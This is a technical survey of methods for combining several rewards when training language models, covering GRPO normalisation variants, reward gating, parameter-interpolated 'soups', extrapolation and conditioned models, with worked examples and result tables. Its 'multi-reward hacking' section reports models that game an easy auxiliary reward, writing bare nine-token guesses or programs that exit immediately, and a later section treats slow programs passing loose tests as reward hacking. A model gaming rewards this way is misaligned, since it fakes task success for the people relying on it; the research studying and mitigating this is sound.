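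One drawback of standardising each reward separately is that a goal the model has nearly achieved can still strongly affect individual updates. If 15 of 16 answers meet a length limit, the one that fails gets a standardised length score of −3.9, compared with −1 for a failure when half the answers fail. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ also gives reward $i$ a new coefficient, proportional to $\mu_i/\sigma_i$, in every group of answers. The model no longer maximises any fixed weighted sum, so it is harder to say which balance a given μ stands for.

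### Adapting the sum during training

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give more influence to the rewards that vary more, on the theory that these carry a stronger learning signal. They standardise each reward and then multiply it by $\mu_k\sigma_k / \sum_l \mu_l\sigma_l$. The standard deviation $\sigma_k$ cancels, which leaves

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k\,(R_k - \text{mean}(R_k))}{\sum_l \mu_l\,\sigma_l}.$$

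DVAO's numerator is the weighted sum minus its mean, so DVAO ranks the answers in a group exactly as GRPO does on the raw sum and differs only in the divisor. For the four maths answers it gives −0.97, 0.82, −0.37 and 0.52, so both correct answers still score below the incorrect ones. Jiang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out such a large mismatch in scale. DVAO's divisor is larger than GRPO's unless the rewards are perfectly correlated, so prompts on which the rewards conflict produce smaller updates. Any benefit must come from this change in how much each prompt counts.

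They compared the methods on five sets of maths problems, with equal coefficients for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Within limit | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy only | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Weighted sum | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
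| Separate standardisation | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

DVAO beats the weighted sum by 3.2 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. Each row reports a single checkpoint, so the smaller gap in particular could be noise. Jiang and colleagues also trained models with five different coefficients on accuracy, from 0.1 to 0.9, and DVAO gave the better Pareto front on both maths and tool use.

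Surprisingly, GDPO ended up far less accurate than the untrained models. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, GDPO differs from separate standardisation only by adding the batch step, yet Liu and colleagues found that removing this step sometimes made training fail. The step's effect probably depends on other training settings. GDPO did reasonably well in Jiang and colleagues' tool-use tests, with 52.7% accuracy on the smaller model against 51.0% for the weighted sum.

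Lu and colleagues propose two kinds of dynamic reward weighting. The first is for developers who already have coefficients in mind. After each training step, it measures the model's rewards on held-out problems and calculates how much the new result adds to the hypervolume of the front found so far. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV}),$$

where ΔHV is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 when the model makes no progress and approaches 2 when it makes a lot. Since every reward gets the same factor, the balance between them stays fixed, and the factor acts more like a variable learning rate. Under standard GRPO it should cancel completely, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any common factor. The method's apparent gains with GRPO are therefore puzzling, unless the implementation leaves that division out.

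Tests of this method on Qwen3-8B used rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, with three reinforcement learning algorithms and three sets of coefficients. The method beat fixed coefficients on all three rewards in four of the nine comparisons. Using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with half of the total coefficient on accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and shortened the average answer from 837 to 827 tokens. With equal coefficients, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%.

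Their second method does change the balance. It uses gradients to estimate how much the model improves overall from learning each reward, then shifts the coefficients towards the rewards that help most. On Qwen3-8B, the resulting Pareto front dominated those from three fixed sets of coefficients. The method is meant for cases where nobody has stated a preference among the rewards, so it doesn't help a user who has one.

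Lu and colleagues also expect that changing the coefficients during training will reach trade-offs that fixed coefficients miss. In the simplest case, this wouldn't make the model favor response C. If each update multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its weighted reward, the outcome after many updates depends only on the average coefficients, and for every average, at least one of A and B has a higher weighted reward than C.

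### When the easier reward takes over

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that even when two rewards are both pass/fail, and so have the same scale, training can sacrifice the more important one because the other is easier to earn. They analyse a single prompt with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. The model chooses between three strategies with fixed chances of success.

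| Strategy | Earns both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably a serious attempt earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the primary-favouring strategy is correct 91% of the time and the auxiliary-favouring one 10% of the time. But the auxiliary-favouring strategy has the higher average total reward, 1.10 compared with 1.01, because a short answer always earns the brevity reward and a serious attempt sometimes earns nothing.

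Their theorem covers any symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning one that gives the same result when the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also give a higher reward for one success than for none, and at least as high a reward for two as for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's expected updates drive the probability of the auxiliary-favouring strategy towards 1 from any starting point. In one simulation, the primary-favouring strategy began with a probability of 45% and the auxiliary-favouring one with 5%. The probability of the primary-favouring strategy first rose, then fell to zero after a total of about 10,000 GRPO updates.

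The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The model can switch strategies but never improves at either, so it can't learn to write correct answers more briefly. Both strategies have the same chance of earning both rewards. The analysis follows average updates and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

Whether the outcome counts as hacking also depends on the user. Someone who values the rewards equally is better off with 1.10 than with 1.01. If the user's reward is itself a weighted sum, the outcome is bad only when ρ times the primary coefficient exceeds the auxiliary coefficient. To that extent, the theorem is a reason for users with unequal priorities to avoid equal coefficients.

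The proof applies to GRPO and Dr. GRPO but not to MO-GRPO, whose advantages depend on more than the combined reward. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and the same starting point, MO-GRPO collapsed at η = 0.1 but kept the primary-favouring strategy at η = 0.2. The evidence that normalisation fails to prevent collapse therefore comes mainly from experiments with real models.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems with an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems where at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

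| Training | pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Reward only if correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The models in the middle four rows stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess. They still beat the untrained model, probably because the untrained model's answers often hit the 512-token limit. When the auxiliary reward was instead given for negative final answers, which are right for only about 5% of the problems, MO-GRPO's pass@4 fell to 0.021 and nearly all its answers were negative. In programming, models rewarded for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds learned to write programs that exit immediately.

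Jiang and colleagues saw no such collapse with separate standardisation, probably because of the length limits. Their starting models already met the limit in over 90% of answers, so guessing gained little. Li and colleagues set a limit of 200 tokens, well below the average of 310 used by the model trained only on correctness. Normalisation seems least adequate when the auxiliary reward requires a real change in how the model works. Li and colleagues did not include GDPO in their comparison, but in Jiang's maths results it had near-perfect length scores and very low accuracy, which looks like the same failure.

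### Why a small coefficient may not help

In GRPO, the coefficient on a brevity reward has no effect on problems the model can't yet solve, because rewards are standardised within each group of answers. Suppose the coefficient is 0.1 and GRPO samples eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong and two of them short. The short answers score 0.1 and the rest score 0, and standardising turns these scores into advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. A coefficient of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same advantages.

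This makes it hard to find a safe coefficient. With the negative-answer reward, a coefficient of 0.1 preserved Qwen3-4B's accuracy, but Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every value tried from 0.1 to 0.5, though it took longer at the lower values. Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier than the others, models often concentrate on it regardless of its coefficient. Li and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With β = 0.01, the models still collapsed in the brevity task, and with β = 1 they stopped learning.

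Dr. GRPO with a small auxiliary coefficient is worth testing. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small coefficient stays small. In the three-strategy model, it keeps the primary-favouring strategy whenever the ratio of the auxiliary coefficient to the primary one is below ρ. Li's Dr. GRPO baseline used equal coefficients, for which the theorem already predicts failure. Very hard problems would still be an obstacle, because ρ is close to zero for them.

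### Gating the auxiliary reward

Li and colleagues' own remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when the answer also earns the primary one:

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

In this formula, λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus, not a coefficient applied to a model. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct short answer scores 1. For the four maths answers in the earlier table, with brevity divided by 10, the formula gives advantages of 0.84, −0.99, 1.15 and −0.99. Both correct answers now have positive advantages, and the shorter one has the larger advantage.

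To choose the primary reward, or anchor, TAG briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and measures the KL divergence per token from the starting model. It picks the reward with the smallest divergence, on the reasoning that shortcuts such as bare guesses are extremely rare in the starting model, so learning one produces a large divergence. In the Qwen3-4B brevity experiment, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, and the test chose correctness in every setting. The test is only a heuristic, because a reward for something the model already does would barely change the model and could be chosen without being important.

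The gated model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the equal sum. This was about five points below training on correctness alone, but answers were 44% shorter. In programming, with a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, gating did not lower pass@4 (0.595 against 0.593), and the average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues had already described this kind of gate, which gives an easier reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold. For two pass/fail rewards added with equal coefficients, their rule gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for an answer that is only correct, and 2 for one that earns both rewards. This is the same as TAG at λ = 1, except for the scale.

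Li and colleagues prove that gating leads to the primary-favouring strategy for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above zero and η is below 1. Their experiments suggest that a very large λ would fail in practice. As λ grows, the reward for a correct long answer shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches one that rewards only answers that are both correct and short. The model trained with that rule collapsed to nine-token guesses. The theorem doesn't predict this because it assumes that both strategies are equally likely to earn both rewards. In the experiment, about 20% of guesses were both correct and short, compared with 12% of answers from the model trained on correctness alone. Partial credit for long correct answers therefore seems to matter as much as giving no credit for short wrong ones.

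Gating also rules out trade-offs that some users may want. A short wrong answer gets no reward at any λ, which suits mathematics, but a user who would accept a few more mistakes for much faster replies can't express that preference through λ. TAG also assumes that one reward is primary, and Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several are or none is, as is probably the case with helpfulness and harmlessness. In the example with responses A, B and C, a gate requiring at least 5 on the first reward would give B no credit, although B is the best response for every user whose coefficient on that reward is below one half.

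## Interpolating the parameters of separately trained models

A weighted sum fixes the balance between rewards before training starts, and every other balance requires another run. In 2023, Rame and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, a method that requires fewer training runs. A developer trains one expert for each reward and then averages the experts' parameters. The coefficients of this average, λ, set the balance between rewards, as μ does in a weighted sum, but the developer can choose them after training.

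Averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a bad one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

### The recipe

All the experts start from the same model, and the developer trains them with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the reward. This gives N sets of parameters, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. Any choice of coefficients then defines a new model:

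$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i\,\theta_i.$$

With coefficients of 0.7 on the first expert and 0.3 on the second, a parameter that is 0.50 in the first and 0.60 in the second becomes 0.53. If the experts are adapters on one frozen model, interpolation changes only the adapter parameters.

To choose λ, the developer draws many values of λ from the simplex, builds the model for each, and keeps the one that scores best on the user's reward over validation prompts. If the user can state coefficients μ for the proxies, the developer can instead set λ = μ. The chosen model is the same size as a single expert, so it generates text as quickly.

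Rewarded soups take one training run per reward, so four rewards need four runs instead of the 286 in a grid of weighted sums. Trying another λ requires only generating and scoring some text. Adding a reward later requires training one more expert, and the old ones remain usable. The runs also don't need to communicate, so different organisations could train experts on data they can't share.

### Two working hypotheses

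Rame and colleagues rest the method on two statements that they call working hypotheses, because they support them mainly with experiments. In the first, $R_k(\theta)$ is the average score of the model with parameters θ on reward $k$. For every reward and every λ in the simplex,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i).$$

A developer could achieve the right-hand side without merging the models, by sending each prompt to expert $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. So the hypothesis is that the averaged model does at least as well on every reward as a random choice between the experts. This requirement is modest, but a merged network that produced gibberish would fail it.

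The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the averaged models form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some λ gives a model with exactly those scores.

By their Lemma 1, some λ gives a model that is optimal for the user if the second hypothesis holds and the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, $\hat R = \sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i$.

To prove this, let θ be a model that maximises $\hat R$. If another model beat θ on one reward and matched or beat it on the rest, that model would have a higher weighted sum, which is impossible, so θ lies on the Pareto front. (When some $\hat\mu_i$ is zero, the other model might only tie, but it is then also optimal and can replace θ.) By the second hypothesis, some averaged model has the same score as θ on every reward, so it has the same weighted sum and is also optimal.

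The argument depends almost entirely on the hypothesis. The lemma proves only that a right λ exists, not that it equals $\hat\mu$, and it doesn't cover users whose reward isn't a weighted sum of the proxies.

### Why the experts need a shared start

Earlier work found that networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model often show linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance doesn't collapse anywhere on the straight line between their parameters. That work measured performance with one score, such as accuracy, in supervised learning. The first hypothesis extends the finding to reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each expert.

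Networks trained from scratch don't have the property, and a small example shows one reason. Suppose a network with two hidden units outputs $\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$. It computes the absolute value of $x$ with either $w = (1, -1)$ or $w = (-1, 1)$, because switching between them only swaps the roles of the two units. Averaging the two sets of weights gives $w = (0, 0)$, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

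If two networks both start at $(1, -1)$ and fine-tuning moves them slightly, say to $(1.1, -1)$ and $(1, -1.2)$, their units keep the same roles. Their average, $(1.05, -1.1)$, still computes approximately the absolute value. Some researchers have tried to make averaging work for independently trained networks by reordering the units first, but Rame and colleagues describe the results so far as moderate.

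When the experts are close together, averaging their parameters is nearly the same as averaging their outputs. Write $\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$ and let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's output. A first-order expansion around $\theta_\lambda$ gives

$$f(x,\theta_1) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\,\nabla f \cdot (\theta_1-\theta_2), \qquad f(x,\theta_2) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) - (1-\lambda)\,\nabla f \cdot (\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

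Multiply the first line by $1-\lambda$ and the second by λ, then add them. The gradient terms cancel, and what remains is

$$(1-\lambda)\,f(x,\theta_1) + \lambda\,f(x,\theta_2) = f(x,\theta_\lambda) + O\big(\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2\big).$$

The error from averaging parameters instead of outputs grows with the square of the distance between the parameters. For the function $f = \theta^2$, averaging the parameters 1 and 1.1 gives an output of 1.1025, while averaging their outputs gives 1.105, an error of 0.0025. If the second parameter is 2, the results are 2.25 and 2.5, so the parameters are ten times as far apart and the error is a hundred times as large.

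Long training runs are a concern because the experts' weights may move too far apart for interpolation to work. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summarisation and image captioning, and interpolation still worked well. This was a fairly mild test, because the original summarisation runs made only two passes over the data.

The approximation explains why an averaged model can behave sensibly. It doesn't explain why such a model should lie on the Pareto front.

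### A best compromise that lies off the line

A model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, is enough to separate the two hypotheses. Let the rewards be

$$R_1 = -(x^2 + 4y^2), \qquad R_2 = -\big(4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big).$$

The expert for $R_1$ is at (0, 0) and the expert for $R_2$ is at (1, 1). Each gets a perfect score of zero on its own reward.

| Model | $x$ | $y$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
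| Expert for $R_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Expert for $R_2$ | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Midpoint of the experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| Best model for equal coefficients | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

The first hypothesis holds here. A random choice between the experts would average −2.5 on each reward, while the midpoint gets −1.25. In general, the averaged model scores $-5\lambda^2$ on $R_1$, which is never lower than the random choice's $-5\lambda$.

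The second hypothesis fails because every model strictly between the two experts is dominated by some model off the line joining them. For example, the model at (0.8, 0.2) is off the line and beats the midpoint on both rewards.

This is because $R_1$ is four times as sensitive to $y$ as to $x$, while $R_2$ is four times as sensitive to $x$ as to $y$. A good compromise therefore takes $x$ mostly from the second expert and $y$ mostly from the first, but interpolation has to use the same λ for both parameters. If it could use λ = 0.8 for $x$ and λ = 0.2 for $y$, it would produce exactly the best model.

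Rame and colleagues analyse interpolation for quadratic rewards, which approximate any smooth reward when the parameters stay in a small region. In the simplest case, each reward falls off from its maximum equally fast in every direction, at a rate $\eta_i$. The best model for a user with coefficients $\hat\mu$ is then an average of the experts, with $\lambda_i$ proportional to $\hat\mu_i\eta_i$. Setting $\lambda$ equal to the user's coefficients can therefore be wrong even when interpolation is optimal. For example, if the second reward falls off four times as fast as the first, a user with equal coefficients needs a weight of 0.8 on the second expert.

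They also treat two rewards whose sensitivities differ between directions, provided that the same set of directions describes both. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities in any of these directions, and suppose each expert scores Δ below the other on the other's reward. The best averaged model then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\Delta \cdot \frac{p^2\,(M-1)^2}{M + p\,(M-1)^2}, \qquad p = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat\mu),$$

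where $\hat\mu$ is the coefficient on the second reward. In the example, $M = 4$, Δ = 5 and $\hat\mu = 0.5$, so the bound is 0.45. That is exactly the gap between the midpoint's weighted sum of −1.25 and the optimum's −0.8, so the example is as bad as the theory allows for these values. With equal coefficients, the bound is about 3% of Δ for $M = 2$ and 17% for $M = 10$. It is zero for $M = 1$, when the second hypothesis holds exactly.

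Nobody knows $M$ for a real language model, and real experts do not perfectly maximise their rewards, so the formula is more useful for showing what goes wrong than for predicting the loss. A method that gives each parameter its own λ, based on an estimate of how sensitive the model is to that parameter, already existed in 2023, but the estimates were hard to compute for billions of parameters.

### The 2023 experiments

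For text, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B with adapters, first fine-tuned to follow instructions and then trained with PPO. The main task was to summarise a news article or a Reddit post in one sentence. One reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models with models trained on weighted sums of the rewards, keeping everything else the same. They made the same comparison for image captions, with BLEU-1 and ROUGE as the rewards. The table gives hypervolumes under their convention, in which lower is better.

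| Task | Rewarded soups | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The weighted sum is about 8% better on news and 1% worse on Reddit, so two training runs did about as well as a whole series. This is the paper's main result. In both summarisation tasks and in captioning, the averaged models also scored above the straight line between the experts, as the first hypothesis requires.

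These numbers are weaker evidence for the second hypothesis than they appear. The true Pareto front is unknown, so the researchers used weighted-sum training as a stand-in for it. But weighted-sum training has its own problems, such as one reward dominating another, so a model that matches it isn't necessarily optimal.

The merged models didn't lose fluency. Their summaries were about as predictable to GPT-2 and another language model as the experts' summaries, and the scores changed gradually along the line between the experts. For an article about mobs in Malawi killing people they took for vampires, the summary stayed nearly the same as λ moved from the completeness expert towards the accuracy expert, up to λ = 0.1. At 0.2, it began to include the number of people killed.

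Rame and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B on technical questions, film reviews and conversations with an assistant. The averaged models did about as well on these tasks as a model trained on the equal sum of the rewards, and in one assistant test the researchers averaged four experts. Most of these reward models were different attempts to measure whether an answer is adequate, so the tests provide little evidence about users who want opposite things.

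In captioning, Rame and colleagues averaged the parameters of five experts, one each for BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr. The starting network had already been tuned for CIDEr, and they used it as the CIDEr expert because further training on CIDEr had improved none of the five metrics. The averaged model beat the starting network on every metric except CIDEr.

The captioning experiments also tested how to choose λ. For users with different coefficients μ on BLEU-1 and ROUGE, setting λ = μ came close to the best result, as did choosing λ on separate validation data. This is reassuring because, in the quadratic analysis, the best λ can differ considerably from μ. However, the experiments tested only one pair of rewards, both of which measure word overlap with a reference.

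In the comparison of BLEU-4 with ROUGE, the captioning models' scores differed by no more than about 0.7 BLEU points and half a ROUGE point. Human raters usually see no difference in quality between translation systems whose scores are this close, so these experiments are better evidence about the shape of the Pareto front than about the quality of captions.

### When interpolation fails

Interpolation works best when the rewards are similar, as Rame and colleagues acknowledge. The averaged models clearly outperformed models trained on weighted sums with BLEU-4 and ROUGE as the rewards, but did worse with BLEU-1 and METEOR. METEOR was the outlier among the five metrics, since training on it lowered the other scores.

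Image generation showed the same pattern. With two reward models for aesthetic quality, interpolation gave the better Pareto front, and moving the first expert's parameters slightly towards the second's even raised the reward the first was trained on. Adding a reward related to unsafe images, which was inversely correlated with image quality, made the results worse.

There are two likely reasons. Experts trained on opposed rewards probably end up too far apart for averaging their parameters to approximate averaging their outputs. Opposed rewards may also be sensitive to different parameters, which raises $M$ in the error bound. In such cases, the researchers suggest training some models on weighted sums of the rewards and interpolating between those models.

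Averaging can also undo the training. In visual grounding, an equal average of the experts for small, medium and large objects only recovered the starting model's accuracy, though joint training did no better. Other researchers have also found text classification models that are not linearly connected even though they were fine-tuned from a shared start.

### One expert per stated preference

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the method to preferences that people might state. They chose three dimensions with two opposite options each: simple or expert-level, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. This gave six preferences, each with its own expert model, and eight possible user profiles. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses on one preference at a time, and the researchers used these comparisons to train reward models. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter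 model on each preference with PPO.

For a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the developer averages the three models trained for those traits. The developer never averages the simple and expert-level models together, so the design avoids the most direct conflicts, which interpolation handles worst.

The strongest competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. The table gives win rates in per cent, excluding ties.

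| Judge | Soups against the prompted model | Soups, average over all rivals | Prompted model, average over all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.0 | 55.2 | 52.5 |
| People | 43.8 | 55.3 | 58.7 |

GPT-4's judgments slightly favored the merged models, while human evaluators preferred the prompted one. Each comparison used at most 400 prompts, 50 for each of the eight users, so chance alone would move a win rate by about 2.5 points, and GPT-4's preference is barely larger than that. The human evaluation was even smaller, so it is also inconclusive. But GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, which is a good reason to trust the human judgments more.

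The better argument for merging is that it requires less training. Ten two-way preferences give 1,024 possible combinations, but merging needs only 20 experts. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they trained two new experts for the merged models and retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models 59% of the time. The comparison with 1,024 combinations assumes that a prompted model must be trained on every combination, which may not be true.

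### Experts trained on mixed rewards

*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the best compromise models can lie off the line between the experts. It trains each expert on a mixture of rewards that favours one, rather than on a single reward. For two rewards, the first expert might maximise $0.7R_1 + 0.3R_2$ and the second $0.3R_1 + 0.7R_2$. Because these experts are already compromises, the line between them passes closer to the best models for users who want a balance of the two rewards.

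In the two-parameter example, these experts are at about (0.63, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.37). Their midpoint, (0.77, 0.23), loses 1.61 in total, compared with 1.60 for the best possible model and 2.5 for the midpoint of the original experts.

The user's preferred reward weights μ now have to be converted into interpolation coefficients λ, because λ = (1, 0) no longer means that only the first reward counts. Xie and colleagues put the mixture on which each expert trained in a column of a matrix $B$ and solve $B\lambda = \mu$, which gives $\lambda = B^{-1}\mu$. For experts trained on (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a user with μ = (0.6, 0.4) gets λ = (0.75, 0.25), since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. When the researchers skipped this conversion and set λ = μ, one of three trade-offs came out worse than with ordinary rewarded soups.

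Results improve for users with intermediate preferences but get worse for users with extreme ones. For μ = (1, 0), the formula gives λ = (1.75, −0.75), so the developer has to move past the first expert, away from the second. In the two-parameter example, the resulting model loses 0.23 on $R_1$, while the original expert for that reward loses nothing.

Xie and colleagues motivate their method with a similar quadratic example that makes ordinary soups look worse than they are. The rewards in the example have different overall sensitivities, and it sets λ = μ = 0.5, which gives a weighted sum 0.90 below the optimum. The best point on the same line, at λ ≈ 0.71, is only 0.26 below it. Most of the gap comes from the choice of λ, so choosing λ on validation data would shrink it.

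The paper's experiments are among the more useful recent comparisons of soups with other methods. They used LLaMA-2 7B for assistant and Reddit summarization tasks, and the smaller T5-large for long answers to questions. MOD combines the experts' predictions during text generation, while RiC trains one model to follow desired reward levels stated in the prompt. In this table, a higher hypervolume is better.

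| Trade-off | Weighted sum | Rewarded soups | MOD | RiC | Bone soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful / harmless | – | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpful / humorous | – | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithful / preferred summary | – | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Factual / relevant | 0.27 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.35 |
| Complete / relevant | 0.61 | 0.82 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Factual / complete | 0.16 | 0.17 | – | – | 0.20 |

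Bone soups beat ordinary soups on all six trade-offs, and ordinary soups are roughly level with MOD. RiC has the best hypervolume for summaries and the worst for the assistant. For summaries, however, only 6 of its models were on the front, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, a weakness that the hypervolume does not show.

The figures for the weighted sum are not a fair measure of that method because they come from only two or three points per front, compared with nine to eleven for the soups, and more points usually give a larger hypervolume. When the team trained for all three qualities of a long answer at once, the weighted sum's front dominated that of ordinary soups, which is a less favourable result for rewarded soups than the 2023 results.

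All these scores come from reward models, and the team that invented bone soups ran the tests. Bone soups also add a step that moves the merged model 10% to 50% farther from the starting model, which may explain part of the gain.

Experts trained on mixed rewards have also been used outside language modelling. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. One expert favours situations likely to cause a crash and the other favours realistic driving, but each expert's reward includes some of both goals. The researchers interpolate between the two experts to make the tests gradually harder.

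### Going past the experts

The average can still be computed when λ is below 0 or above 1. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) studied such values in models that write programs for competition problems. A loose reward checked the programs only on short inputs, so a slow brute-force program could pass. A strict reward used every test, including large inputs that time out slow programs. The team trained separate 32-billion-parameter models with several levels of strictness between these extremes.

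All the models solved about the same share of hard problems, but they failed in different ways. Loosely trained models more often wrote programs that ran out of time or memory, while strictly trained ones more often wrote programs that gave wrong answers. Interpolating between a loose and a strict model reproduced this range of behaviour with two training runs instead of six. This result extends the 2023 finding to much larger models and to long reasoning, tool use and work in a terminal.

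The loose model is at λ = 0 and the strict one at λ = 1. As λ rose from about −0.5 to 1.5, slow programs steadily became less common and wrong answers more common. Outside this range, the models began to run out of tokens before giving a usable answer, and the share of solved problems fell. The range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

At λ = 2, the model's correct programs ran faster than the strict model's. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, the speed-up averaged 1.14 times (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The average was 1.30 times on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second.

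Zheng and colleagues present extrapolation as a remedy for a form of reward hacking, in which they train one model on a reward that encourages the bad behaviour and then move away from that model. This suppressed slow programs but mostly exchanged one kind of failure for another, and a user who only wants solved problems gained almost nothing from any single λ. That result would be expected if the strict model was already near the best solve rate on the line. Moving past an expert can improve a quality that its reward measures only indirectly, such as speed, but it cannot improve a reward that the expert has already maximised.

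Interpolation may still help despite the flat solve rate, because about 47% of the hard problems were solvable at some values of λ and not at others. Splitting 250 attempts among five models along the line, chosen with hindsight, raised the share solved by 3.3% over the same number of attempts without the split.

### Updates that add up exactly

Extrapolation becomes unreliable because the network's output bends as the parameters move farther from the start. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, removes the bend by training a linearised model. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and τ the change in its parameters, the output is

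$$f(x,\theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau,$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter at the starting point. DPO trains one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity, and the developer combines them as $\theta_0 + \lambda_1\tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2\tau_{\text{verb}}$. If the coefficients sum to 1, this is ordinary parameter interpolation. They don't have to, so a user can have both updates at full strength.

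In the linearised model, the effects of the updates on the output add up exactly, and the squared-distance error disappears. This holds only if the linearised model also generates the text, because adding the same updates to the ordinary network brings the error back.

Erdogan compared this method with adding updates from ordinary DPO, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On 100 prompts scored by a reward model, the linearised updates gave more helpful answers at similar or lower verbosity across almost the whole front. The difference was largest when the coefficient on the verbosity update went as high as 5, where the ordinary updates made helpfulness collapse at some settings while the linearised ones changed it smoothly. The two ordinary updates were nearly perpendicular in most layers, so even such updates can interfere when a developer scales them up.

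Training a linearised model took about 3.5 hours per preference instead of 2.5, because every forward pass has to compute the effect of the update separately. The model also can't learn anything that depends on nonlinear effects of changing the parameters, which may limit it on tasks harder than adjusting the length and helpfulness of answers.

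## Training one model to follow a stated preference

A conditioned model is a single model that receives the coefficients as an input and learns to answer accordingly. The developer trains it directly on intermediate balances, whereas parameter interpolation produces these balances without training on them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the idea of conditioning is older than language models. Reinforcement learning researchers had already built agents that take the coefficients as an input.

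In each training step, the developer draws coefficients μ at random, gives them to the model with a prompt, and scores the model's response by the weighted sum under the same μ. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p}\Big[\sum_i \mu_i\, R_i(\theta, \mu)\Big],$$

where $R_i(\theta,\mu)$ is the average score on reward $i$ when the model receives μ, and $p$ is the distribution from which the developer draws μ.

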